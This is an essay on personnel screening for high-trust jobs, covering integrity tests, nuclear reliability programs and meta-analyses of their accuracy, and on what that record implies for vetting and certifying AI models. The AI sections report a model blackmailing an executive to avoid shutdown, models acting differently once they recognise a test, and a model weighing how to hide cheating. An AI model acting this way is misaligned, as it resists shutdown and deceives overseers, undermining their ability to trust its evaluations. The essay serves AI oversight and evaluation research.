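# Psychological screening for high-trust jobs and what it implies for certifying AI systems

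## How people are screened for high-trust jobs and how accuracy is measured

Psychological screening for high-trust jobs means testing, interviewing and investigating people before an employer gives them the power to do serious harm. Police forces, intelligence agencies, nuclear forces, airlines and space agencies all do it in some form. The methods grew out of military psychiatry and, later, retailers' efforts to prevent employee theft.

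A job is high-trust when the person in it has access to something dangerous or valuable, has discretion over how to use it, and can do irreversible damage. An airline pilot meets all three conditions, while a supermarket cashier has access and a little discretion but handles money that the shop can replace.

The US armed forces grade their nuclear posts mainly by access. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for staff who work with nuclear weapons, someone with access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to damage or launch it holds a "critical" position. A crane operator who has access but no such knowledge holds a "controlled" position, and the clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. Posts also differ in how much discretion they give. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear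 Weapons*, pointed out that the US Navy had no electronic locks on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers could launch them without higher authorization. Land-based missiles could be launched only after an authorization code had arrived and four officers in two separate launch capsules had agreed.

### Where the tests came from

Written personality tests began as a response to shell shock, the mix of tremors, nightmares and amnesia that sent 15 percent of British soldiers home during the First World War. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Personality Test Was Developed During World War I* recounts that the American Psychological Association asked Robert Woodworth, a Columbia University professor, for a way to spot recruits likely to break down. He collected symptoms from the case histories of affected soldiers and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Have you ever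 been afraid of going insane?" He dropped any question that more than a quarter of a normal comparison group answered yes to, which left about 100. College students answered yes to around ten of them, while patients diagnosed with hysteria or shell shock scored in the 30s or 40s.

Recruits who scored above a set threshold would go on to an in-person psychological evaluation. Woodworth tried the form on more than 1,000 recruits, but the war ended before the army could add it to the standard examination, so the army never learned whether high scorers broke down more often in combat.

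Other psychologists reused many of Woodworth's questions in the tests they wrote for civilian life over the next 15 years. Some managers believed that union organizers were neurotic and gave workers such tests, hoping to prevent labor unrest. In the early 1940s, Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley of the University of Minnesota produced the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, a much longer true-or-false questionnaire for diagnosing mental disorder. They kept the questions that separated psychiatric patients from other people, whatever those questions seemed to be about. Woodworth's test and the MMPI were both designed to detect mental illness, not to measure whether someone would steal, take bribes or leak secrets.

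### Four instruments

An integrity test is a questionnaire designed to predict theft, rule-breaking and other harmful conduct at work. Psychologists call such conduct, when deliberate, counterproductive work behavior, which ranges from absenteeism to sabotage. Psychologist Paul Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the early tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s. "Overt" tests use direct questions about dishonesty, such as how common theft is, how harshly employers should punish it, what the applicant has already taken, and whether pocketing minor workplace supplies counts as theft. Personality-based tests use questions with a hidden purpose, such as "How often do you blush?", to look for traits like thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. The questions about workplace supplies and blushing come from *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment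 Screening* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress. The agency estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used integrity tests, mainly to hire shop clerks and similar workers, so much of the evidence on honesty testing comes from jobs with much lower stakes than work in a missile silo.

Clinical inventories are long standardized questionnaires for mental disorder and problem traits, and the MMPI is the best known. For a police or similar post, a psychologist typically reads the pattern of scores, interviews the candidate and advises the employer. The MMPI was first used in hospitals, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that psychologists disagreed about giving it to normal populations because it had been validated on psychiatric inpatients. The user's manual for the revised version, the MMPI-2, accepted its use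 in hiring for jobs that involve public safety and trust, or hazardous work in which personality affects performance. Even for those jobs, an employer is not supposed to decide on the inventory alone.

In a background investigation for a security clearance, investigators compare what the applicant declared on a security questionnaire with official records and the accounts of people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether the applicant may have access to classified information at a given level. The Department of Defense normally requires Top Secret eligibility for critical nuclear positions and Secret eligibility for controlled positions, with a new investigation every five years. People in designated nuclear command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).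 An investigation can find only what has left a trace, so someone with no convictions, no bad debts and nobody willing to speak against them will usually pass, whatever they may do later.

Reliability programs certify people for nuclear or similar duties, monitor them afterward and can remove them. In the military version, a certifying official reads the candidate's clearance investigation and personnel file, gets medical advice on their health records, interviews them and decides whether to certify them. Drug testing is mandatory. Once certified, members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and the official can suspend them from nuclear duties. The US Department of Energy runs a similar program for people with access to nuclear explosive devices and certain materials. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes it as a system of continuous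 evaluation for judgment impaired by mental disorder, alcohol, drugs or anything else.

Standardized psychological tests have played a limited role in the military program. In 1986 Abrams was still recommending that the program adopt one, such as the MMPI. The 2015 manual calls for a mental health consultation only when a candidate's medical records are inadequate and the medical evaluation indicates a need for one.

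### Measuring accuracy

Judging any of these instruments requires comparing its predictions with what people later did. One retail study from around 1990 is a convenient example because the employer hired everyone who took the integrity test, whatever their score, which is rare. Management later investigated and dismissed 91 people for dishonesty. The Office of Technology Assessment published the counts.

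| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed for dishonesty | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| Not detected | 2,145 | 1,554 | 3,699 |
| Total | 2,220 | 1,570 | 3,790 |

Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991) wrote in *Integrity Testing* that leading experts had called the agency's report scientifically flawed, though Jones worked for a company that published such tests. But these counts came from a test publisher's own research, so they do not depend on the agency's opinion of the industry.

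Researchers judge a test against a later outcome, called the criterion, which here is dismissal for dishonesty. The base rate is the share of a group, before any testing, that will show the behavior. In this group it was 91 of 3,790 people, or 2.4 percent.

Sensitivity is the share of future offenders that a test flags. This test flagged 75 of the 91, or 82 percent. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it clears. Here it cleared 1,554 of 3,699, or 42 percent. A tougher pass mark catches more offenders but also fails more honest people, so it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to offend. Here that was 75 of 2,220, or 3.4 percent, so about 29 of every 30 people who failed were never found to have stolen anything. Even a much better test has a low positive predictive value when offenders are rare.

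The validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between a test score and the later behavior it should predict. It runs from -1 to 1, and a score with an r of zero is of no use for prediction. If the score is treated as simply pass or fail, the table gives an r of about 0.08, which sounds like almost nothing. The same data give a sensitivity of 82 percent, which sounds excellent, so it matters which figure a test publisher's brochure quotes. Across many studies and kinds of misconduct, the average r for integrity tests is higher than in the table, between 0.2 and 0.3 according to Sackett.

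When researchers can follow up only the people who passed the screening, the correlation they measure between scores and later conduct is weaker, an effect called range restriction. Suppose the correlation is 0.30 among all applicants and the employer hires only the top-scoring half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.19, because their scores vary less. Statisticians can correct for this, but they have to make an assumption about the rejected applicants, whose later conduct nobody observed.

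### The people and offenses missing from the data

Rejected applicants are almost always missing from data on screening accuracy. A police force has no reason to keep track of someone it turns away, and without a badge and gun that person never faces the situation the force was worried about. The only clean remedy is to hire people who failed the screening and see what happens. A shop can do that and risk losing some stock, but a nuclear force can't. Screeners therefore find out about bad hires, who eventually cause trouble, but not about good applicants they wrongly rejected.

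Much misconduct is missing as well. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized a survey of over 9,000 employees in which 35 percent of the retail workers who responded admitted to some form of theft. Most of that was abuse of the staff discount, but 6.6 percent admitted taking merchandise. In the study above, management dismissed 2.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked for different employers, but managers probably didn't catch everyone.

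Undetected theft can make a test look less or more accurate than it is, depending on which thieves are caught. If undetected thieves have the same scores as detected ones, the true correlation between scores and theft is higher than the measured one. Test publishers often point out that some of the "honest" people who failed may be thieves whom nobody has caught. But if people who do well on the tests are also better at hiding theft, the measured correlation may overstate the test's accuracy.

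The problem gets worse in high-trust work, where the most serious offenses are often the best hidden. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist on a missile submarine, belonged to the nuclear reliability program and held a high-level clearance. From 1968 he led a ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union, and the authorities did not arrest him until 1985. Any follow-up study in the 1970s would have counted him as a correct pass. Supervisors can also have reasons not to look. Abrams cites an army company commander at a nuclear missile site who for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program, because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements for the people it would catch.

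### What a pass can mean

A pass might support any of three claims, and people who rely on one tend to slide between them.

The most modest claim is that nobody knows of a disqualifying problem, and a clean background investigation supports little more than that. One Department of Defense rule uses nearly the same words. It allows an official to certify someone for a critical position while a periodic reinvestigation is pending if the person holds a current Top Secret investigation, the new request was submitted on time, and the official has reviewed the security questionnaire and is satisfied that there are "no known risks". That judgment covers only what was in the file on the day the official read it. Christy and Rasmussen, whose 1963 work Abrams quotes, observed that the most potentially dangerous situations in the navy had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance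 when first assigned to sensitive duties.

A pass can also mean that someone belongs to a group with a lower risk than average. A validity study can establish this, and Sackett describes the case for integrity tests in terms of whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it. In the retail study, 1.0 percent of those who passed were later dismissed for dishonesty, compared with 2.4 percent of everyone hired. That is a real gain for a shop, but the manager could not tell from the test which 16 of the 1,570 people who passed would be dismissed for dishonesty.

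The strongest claim is that this person is safe to trust with these powers. Certification, a formal finding that other people rely on, tends to sound like this claim. The Department of Energy's *Establishment of and Procedures for the Human Reliability Program* (2018) gives the program's purpose as ensuring that people in the covered positions meet the "highest standards of reliability". To support such a claim, the remaining risk would have to be small both in absolute terms and in proportion to the harm. A drop from 2.4 percent to 1.0 percent is not enough if one bad officer in a hundred is too many. Even after certifying people, nuclear forces keep them under observation and make them work in pairs.

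Companies now give AI systems access to computer networks and let them act without a person approving every step, sometimes where mistakes would be hard to reverse. Researchers already test these models with personality questionnaires and staged temptations. It is unclear whether a good result shows that a model is safe to trust or only that nobody has found a problem yet.

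## Three views of what the human record means for AI systems

Most writers on what a good test result shows about an AI system lean toward one of three views. The vetting view is that organizations should assess, clear and recheck AI models much as they do trusted staff. Supporters of the measurement view go further, arguing that testers can measure a model's dispositions well enough to rely on them, and better than they could measure a person's. The skeptical view is that passing a psychological assessment provides too little evidence about a model to justify certifying it. The views overlap, and some writers give arguments for more than one.

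The debate is mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text in response to a prompt, which may contain instructions, a question or a whole file. When connected to email, databases or other software, the same model can work as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

### Vetting models like staff

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, work out the vetting view in detail in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025). They start from the definition of an insider as a person who betrays an organization's trust, and point out that it works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".

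They divide protection into three parts. Pre-trust measures, which for people include checks on identity, criminal record and work history, come before the organization grants access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting by colleagues, come afterward. Both depend on foundations, which include governance and workplace culture.

Martin and Mercer accept that none of the usual pre-trust checks carries over directly to a model, so they look for the nearest equivalents.

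| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| CV | Model card, a document that gives the model's purpose, intended users and test results |
| Vetting before employment | Evaluations, including tests of honesty, consistency and willingness to cheat |
| Criminal record | A register of AI wrongdoing that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep |
| Nationality and education | Where developers designed and trained the model |
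| Criminal associates, suspicious travel, large debts | The training data, and the values that developers instilled afterward |

Martin and Mercer also see a possible role for personality testing. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful insider behavior, and Martin and Mercer think researchers might find similar statistical links for models. They call the results so far patchy. They also want outsiders to verify developers' claims, because technology companies pay for much of the research on AI safety. They compare this to tobacco companies paying for research on smoking.

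Checks before access can't be enough, since most known human insiders became threats only after they had joined. A model can also change after deployment. Its developers may retrain it on new data, well-meaning staff may keep editing its instructions until it behaves differently, or an outsider may tamper with it. Martin and Mercer suggest adapting the software that flags unusual behavior by people on a network. They would also have models from different vendors check one another's output, much as colleagues notice when someone is acting strangely.

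They want to apply personnel security methods to AI systems, though they describe the evidence on insider risk as weak for people and AI systems alike. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their January 2025 commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, had already said that many personnel security practices have "little solid basis in evidence". They still want to borrow these methods because they think no single check will ever be sufficient for something as complicated as a person or a model, so an organization needs several at once. A weak test can still be useful if another check catches what it misses.

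Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, has made a similar case to the US government. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that insider risk requires only authorized access and actions that damage national security. The usual official definitions cover unintentional harm, so nobody has to decide whether a model has intentions before treating it as a risk. Models now run on classified military networks, and the Department of Defense's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. But most of the rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

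The memorandum first recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, to see whether it would misuse the particular access it is about to get. A general test of good character would not be enough. Second, it recommends monitoring the model continuously once it is in use, and reporting and blocking attempts at misconduct. Pistillo and colleagues also want controls that prevent harm even when a model gets past both the testing and the monitoring.

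Pistillo and colleagues would have the government define in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and set procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and holding a formal review, much as the nuclear reliability programs do with people. They want a model's reliability to be checked regularly after purchase as well. They acknowledge that misbehavior in a staged test doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in real use.

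Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, a US military college, approaches the problem from counterintelligence. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional firm's email account. Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he canceled its shutdown. Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model. Graves thinks it would be a mistake to take comfort from that, because an intelligence agency still has to find out whether the model is doing the job the agency believes it is doing.

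Her main worry is a model that helps analysts decide what to read. It can leave out a report or rank a fact as unimportant, and the analyst never learns that there was a choice. She compares such a model to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to head the anti-Soviet section of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Besides stealing secrets, Philby helped shape how MI6 understood the Soviet Union.

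Agencies reinvestigate cleared officers every few years because people change and adversaries adapt. Graves wants models rechecked too, whenever the threat changes, the developer alters its training process, laboratories discover a new kind of failure, or the agency gives the model different work. A counterintelligence officer inside the agency would be in charge, because a vendor that patches a model still can't withdraw an intelligence estimate the model has already distorted.

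### Measuring models better than people

A job applicant takes a questionnaire once or twice and remembers it the second time. A tester can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, and if each conversation starts afresh, the model won't remember the earlier ones. Researchers who build psychological tests for models see this as a chance to measure properly.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and 11 related tests on subjects such as aggression and creativity. They made 1,250 versions of each of the 419 items by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answers. This produced 523,750 responses per model.

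The volume of responses let the researchers check whether a model's answers were consistent and whether two tests of the same trait agreed. For GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at an average of 0.90. For models not trained to follow instructions, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers concluded that the method can measure some models and not others, which is useful to know before relying on a score.

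Serapio-García and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with what models wrote. Four models wrote social media posts in the voices of 2,250 assigned characters, and software rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The figure isn't comparable with an integrity test's correlation with theft, because it concerns personality expressed in posts. But they present their method as a way to audit models and predict toxic behavior before release. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) makes a similar claim for personality testing.

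Later work supports parts of this case. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated testing gives each model a recognizable profile, though the profile is harder to match across languages. The study calls the validity of human tests for this purpose still provisional. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) adjusted models' Big Five traits and found that the models' safety test results also changed, which suggests that the traits are somewhat related to conduct.

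The careful version of the measurement view is that every test should be checked against behavior before anyone relies on it. Serapio-García recommends this in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, where he warns that a chatbot can claim on a questionnaire to be very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

Such checking is easier with models than with people. A laboratory can put a rejected model into a simulated workplace, tempt it and record what it does, so research on models need not lack data on rejected candidates, as research on human screening does. Testers also don't have to infer an individual model's risk from a group's, because they can run that model through the same situation ten thousand times and count its failures.

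Graves adds that a model's interior is more open to inspection than a person's. An agency can watch an officer's behavior and check their finances but can't inspect their thoughts. Researchers can study a model's training data, examine the internal numbers that determine its output, copy it, pause it and question it at length. She points to natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic technique that translates part of a model's internal activity into readable text. The translations suggested that two Claude models had recognized they were being tested more often than their written answers indicated. In another case, they indicated that a model which had cheated on a training task was considering how to avoid detection. Graves argues that an agency able to look inside a model will find it hard to defend a decision not to, though she doesn't conclude that models are safer than people.

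### Doubting the assessment

A test score is only useful if it describes the thing that took the test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that most personality scores for models do not. A person who worries a lot will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that answered toward one end of the scale on items like the first tended to do the same on items like the second. This tendency accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between the 56 models tested, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

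If that is right, a profile that comes out the same every time may only show that a model reliably picks high numbers. Meyer and colleagues still think measurement may be possible, and call for new assessments designed for models. Others doubt the underlying concepts. In *Personality Without Persons* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues ask whether questionnaires built and validated for humans apply to models at all, now that the results have begun to influence claims about governance. The title of *The Personality Illusion* (2025) refers to a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do.

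It is also unclear what a certificate would certify. Serapio-García and colleagues could set a model's apparent personality at any of nine levels per trait by changing the prompt. They took this as evidence that their method measures something real. A skeptic could instead conclude that the "character" being tested comes largely from the prompt, and that the next customer will write a different one. Martin and Mercer similarly concede that the influence of prompts makes the idea of a model's personality questionable.

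Even with a perfect questionnaire, the subject may behave well only while someone is testing it. Graves writes that any monitoring method is only as good as the subject's inability to perform for it, and she applies this to polygraphs, interviews and models' written reasoning. Anthropic accepts that a model may act differently if it recognizes an evaluation. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that such recognition can undermine security assessments, and asked for deeper access to models' internals. The Anthropic findings that encourage people who want to look inside a model also show that its visible answers can leave out what matters.

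Human screening has failed in this way with others besides John Walker. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, and Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while betraying the CIA. Their employers had far more experience judging people than anyone has judging models. Martin and Mercer think AI insiders may be even harder to catch, partly because a model's training data could include every published case of a human insider. They also note that organizations tend to mistake a lack of evidence of insiders for a lack of risk, and that a long record of accurate answers could help one very damaging lie go unnoticed.

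None of this rules out using AI in sensitive work. A skeptic can accept the controls that Pistillo and colleagues propose for models that have beaten both tests and monitoring, and reject only the idea that an assessment makes those controls less necessary.

### Five points in dispute

The three views differ first on how well a test must predict behavior and whether tests of models can do so. Anyone who treats a test as one layer among several can accept the modest correlations that Sackett reports for integrity tests. Someone who wants to certify a model mainly on its scores needs much stronger correlations. Supporters of the measurement view think tests of models may achieve them, because testers can control the conditions and repeat the test at will. Skeptics reply that repeating a test makes the score more precise but doesn't make the test measure the right thing.

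Repeated testing can also miss rare bad behavior. If a model would sabotage its user in one task in a million, testers would have a 59 percent chance of never seeing it in 523,750 independent trials, the number of responses Serapio-García and colleagues had per model. If the model handled ten million tasks a week, it would commit about ten acts of sabotage a week. Testers can search deliberately for situations that bring out bad behavior, but Anthropic cautions that its failure rates from such searches are only rough, because the scenarios often contain details tailored to particular models. False alarms, however, do less harm than they do with people, because no honest applicant loses a job when a company withdraws a model.

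The disagreement over concealment is about whether examiners can keep detecting it. Job applicants have an obvious reason to give the answers an employer likes. A model may give them because its training rewarded such answers, or because it has recognized the test. Examiners can also read a model's internal activity, a second source of evidence that no employer has for a person. The value of this evidence depends on how completely that activity can be translated, and Graves describes the translation as partial.

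People and AI systems can also change after admission. A person's debts, health and loyalties can shift without the employer knowing. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed until someone retrains it, and a tester can rerun the whole examination on each new version, but its instructions, tools and access may change every week. Martin and Mercer and Graves take this as a reason to keep checking. It can also be a reason to doubt the original certificate, since the conditions under which the model was tested may no longer exist.

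Finally, nobody has settled whether the differences between models and people help or hurt the examiner. Copying a model makes it easier to study, but it also means that one undetected flaw can affect thousands of copies at once. Models need no salary and hold no grudge against a manager, but they tend to get access to far more information than an employee would, and they work faster. Research on human behavior goes back more than a century, and Martin and Mercer see nothing comparable for AI. Some of what keeps people honest may also not carry over to models. The threat of prison can deter an officer from leaking a document, but it isn't clear that anything similar deters a model.

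## Do integrity tests predict misconduct at work?

Integrity tests predict misconduct weakly, and the strength of the correlation depends heavily on who reports the misconduct. Researchers have collected more data on these tests than on most hiring methods.

### What the tests ask

Some publishers of overt tests include applicants' admissions of past theft in the test. Others leave them out and use them to check whether the test works, since people with bad scores should admit to more theft if it does.

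Publishers have claimed that their personality-based tests measure hostility, moral reasoning, energy level, proneness to violence and many other traits. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) looked at the questions on several of these tests and suspected that they all measured much the same trait, conscientiousness, which is the tendency to be careful, dependable and responsible.

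The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers in the United States from giving job applicants lie detector tests, but exempted government agencies. The law did not cover written questionnaires, so a retailer that had relied on the polygraph could switch to an integrity test. But the law can't explain all of the growth in integrity testing. Ones and colleagues wrote in 1992 that use had risen substantially over the previous ten years, which puts the start of the rise well before the ban.

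### The favorable evidence

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones and colleagues, 1993) pools 665 correlations from many separate studies, covering 576,460 data points. The three researchers contacted the publishers of every integrity test they could identify, and some sent back raw computer printouts. None of the three had ever worked with a test publisher, and a Defense Department center for personnel security research funded their work.

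The best-known result from Ones and colleagues is a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' later ratings of job performance. It comes from 23 correlations covering 6,674 people who took the test as applicants. The observed correlation was 0.25. Ones and colleagues first corrected it for unreliable ratings, because supervisors often disagree about the same worker and this lowers the observed correlation. That raised the figure to about 0.35, and a correction for range restriction raised it to 0.41. Both adjustments are standard, but the result estimates how well the test would predict perfectly reliable ratings of all applicants, which employers never have.

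Performance ratings don't record misconduct either. Ones and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.47 between integrity test scores and misconduct of all kinds, but individual results varied greatly. They therefore looked separately at the studies most like real hiring, in which applicants took the test and someone else later recorded their behavior. In those studies, overt tests had a corrected correlation of 0.39 with disruptive behavior in general, which includes absenteeism, lateness and drug use. The figure for personality-based tests was 0.29, based on much more data (76,835 applicants).

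For theft alone, the correlation between overt test scores and employers' records was only 0.13. Ones and colleagues thought this might be too low, because employers' records of theft may be especially unreliable, but they calculated that assuming very unreliable records would raise it only to 0.20. So tests that publishers originally sold as a way to keep out thieves were better at picking out people who would be generally undependable. That is useful to a supermarket but less reassuring to an agency worried about a punctual, hard-working employee who sells documents.

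One result in the 1992 report, however, might suggest that the tests work better in demanding jobs. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.68 in complex jobs, compared with 0.40 in jobs of medium complexity. But the 0.68 figure covers only 2,246 people, and the analysis had to leave out about two-thirds of the results because the studies didn't give enough information about the jobs. Ones and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this result, and it doesn't justify one about hiring for high-trust jobs such as missile crews.

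### Who reports the misconduct

The second large meta-analysis, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), set stricter rules about which studies to include. It responded to complaints that research on these tests was careless and relied too much on unpublished data from the companies that sell them. It included 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test, about half of them written by those companies.

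Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimates were lower throughout than those of Ones and colleagues. The table gives corrected correlations from both meta-analyses. Ones and colleagues corrected for both range restriction and unreliable measures of behavior, while the figures from Van Iddekinge and colleagues are corrected only for unreliability.

| Later behavior | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
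|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct in employee records | 0.32 (all outside sources) | 0.15 |
| Misconduct that other people reported | Included above | 0.11 |

Both teams found much higher correlations when test-takers reported their own misconduct. Those correlations are suspect because someone who admits on one questionnaire to being relaxed about theft will probably admit on the next to having stolen, while a more guarded person will admit to neither. The two sets of answers can therefore correlate strongly even if neither is accurate.

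An extreme result in the 1992 report fits this explanation. Among 27,887 current employees, overt test scores had a corrected correlation of 0.99 with admitted misconduct. No questionnaire predicts behavior that well, so the figure suggests that the test and the admissions were measuring nearly the same thing. Among applicants, who had more reason to be careful about what they admitted, the correlation was 0.46. *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, by Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, has the same weakness. It reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 with students' and employees' admissions of abuse, from studies that collected scores and admissions at about the same time.

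Employee records have the opposite problem, because they leave out whatever the employer never noticed. Ones and colleagues argued that admissions may therefore be no worse than records, and cited research on juvenile delinquents in which admitted and actual behavior correlated at about 0.50. Their argument has some force, so 0.15 could be an underestimate, but it doesn't show that 0.42 is correct. An employer deciding whether to buy a test would do better to plan around the lower figure.

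### The argument over the two meta-analyses

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also compared studies by test publishers with other studies. The corrected correlation with job performance was 0.27 in the publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published their paper in 2012 with two replies to it.

The publishers answered in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), by Harris, Jones and colleagues. They welcomed the finding that integrity tests are related to counterproductive behavior and attributed the meta-analysis's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt were harsher in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012). They wrote that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available data, included scales that weren't integrity tests,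 and handled range restriction badly. They also objected to inferring bias from the comparison between publishers and others, and criticized the meta-analysis for not accounting for several differences between studies at once.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues defended their choice of studies in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). They wanted to know whether integrity tests predict what individuals do at work, and only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met their criteria. Some of the excluded studies gave suspiciously high results. For instance, those comparing integrity tests with polygraph results produced corrected correlations of up to 0.80, but agreement with a polygraph isn't evidence about conduct at work.

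The objection about range restriction makes little difference. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues corrected for range restriction, their estimate for job performance rose from 0.15 to 0.18, still far below 0.41.

Ones and colleagues had a stronger argument when they called for analyzing several differences between studies at once. Studies that rely on admissions also tend to test people and question them about their conduct at the same time, so a simple comparison can't show which feature raises the correlation. But they couldn't fully separate the two features either, because every study they had with admissions as the criterion did the testing and questioning together.

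Test publishers may report higher correlations than other researchers because they have easier access to suitable employers or study better tests, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Still, a buyer has good reason to discount the seller's results when independent studies find less than half the correlation. The 1993 meta-analysis found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but that doesn't remove the concern, because companies that sell tests can publish in journals too.

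The complaints about missing data and wrongly included scales are harder to settle. In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), Sackett and Schmitt compared the two meta-analyses on studies that tested applicants, followed them up later and did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that the difference was unlikely to come from the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections or chance in which studies each team had gathered. Neither team had documented all the individual results it used, so Sackett and Schmitt could not find the cause. The incomplete documentation counts against both papers, and it is odd for the disagreement to remain unexplained in a field with more than half a million data points.

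Sackett returned to the problem in a wider review of hiring methods, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). He and his colleagues argued that psychologists had routinely overcorrected for range restriction and so exaggerated how well most methods predict job performance. The usual mistake was to use a correction suited to studies of applicants in studies of current employees, where it is mostly unnecessary.

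For integrity tests, Sackett and colleagues used only the studies that had followed up applicants, where they thought a correction was justified. A different formula raised the 1993 estimate slightly, to 0.44, while the 2012 estimate stayed at 0.18. They then averaged the two, weighted by sample size, and got 0.31. This put integrity tests level with cognitive ability tests and behind structured interviews, which were at 0.42.

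Averaging 0.44 and 0.18 to get 0.31 is a reasonable stopgap for ranking hiring methods, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Sackett and colleagues also estimated that the correlation would be below 0.05 in about one in ten settings. All of these figures concern job performance, so the best estimates for misconduct are still those from the two older meta-analyses.

### Rejecting the worst-scoring fifth

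An example shows what such correlations mean for an employer. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 800 jobs, and 100 of the applicants would misbehave if hired. The employer gives everyone an integrity test and rejects the 200 with the worst scores. Assume that the scores and people's underlying tendency to misbehave follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

| Correlation | Misbehave among the 800 hired | Would have misbehaved among the 200 rejected | Would have behaved among the 200 rejected |
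|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as choosing at random) | 80 (10.0%) | 20 | 180 |
| 0.15 (employee records) | 72 (9.0%) | 28 | 172 |
| 0.32 (all measures of misconduct) | 62 (7.7%) | 38 | 162 |
| 0.42 (self-reports) | 55 (6.8%) | 45 | 155 |
| 1 (a perfect test) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.15, the employer avoids eight of the 80 bad hires it would otherwise make, and at 0.32 it avoids 18. That is a decent return for a cheap questionnaire. A retail chain that filled 80,000 jobs this way could expect 800 to 1,800 fewer employees who misbehave.

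At either correlation, more than 80 percent of the people rejected would have behaved well. The Office of Technology Assessment had criticized integrity tests for this in 1990, and Ones and colleagues had a good answer. They pointed out that the criticism depends on the assumption that the employer would otherwise hire everybody. With 1,000 applicants and 800 jobs, the employer has to reject 200 people with or without a test. Choosing them at random would reject 180 who would have behaved well, and the test reduces that number to 172 or 162. Even a perfect test would reject 100 people who would have behaved well.

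This answer works for an employer that is filling a fixed number of posts and cares about total misconduct. It doesn't help someone who has to vouch for a particular person. At a correlation of 0.15, an applicant who passes has a 9 percent chance of misbehaving, down from 10 percent before the test, and one who fails has a 14 percent chance.

Correlations of this size are high enough for the vetting view, which requires a test to serve only as one check among several, but most of the original risk remains after a candidate passes.

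## Do psychological evaluations predict police misconduct?

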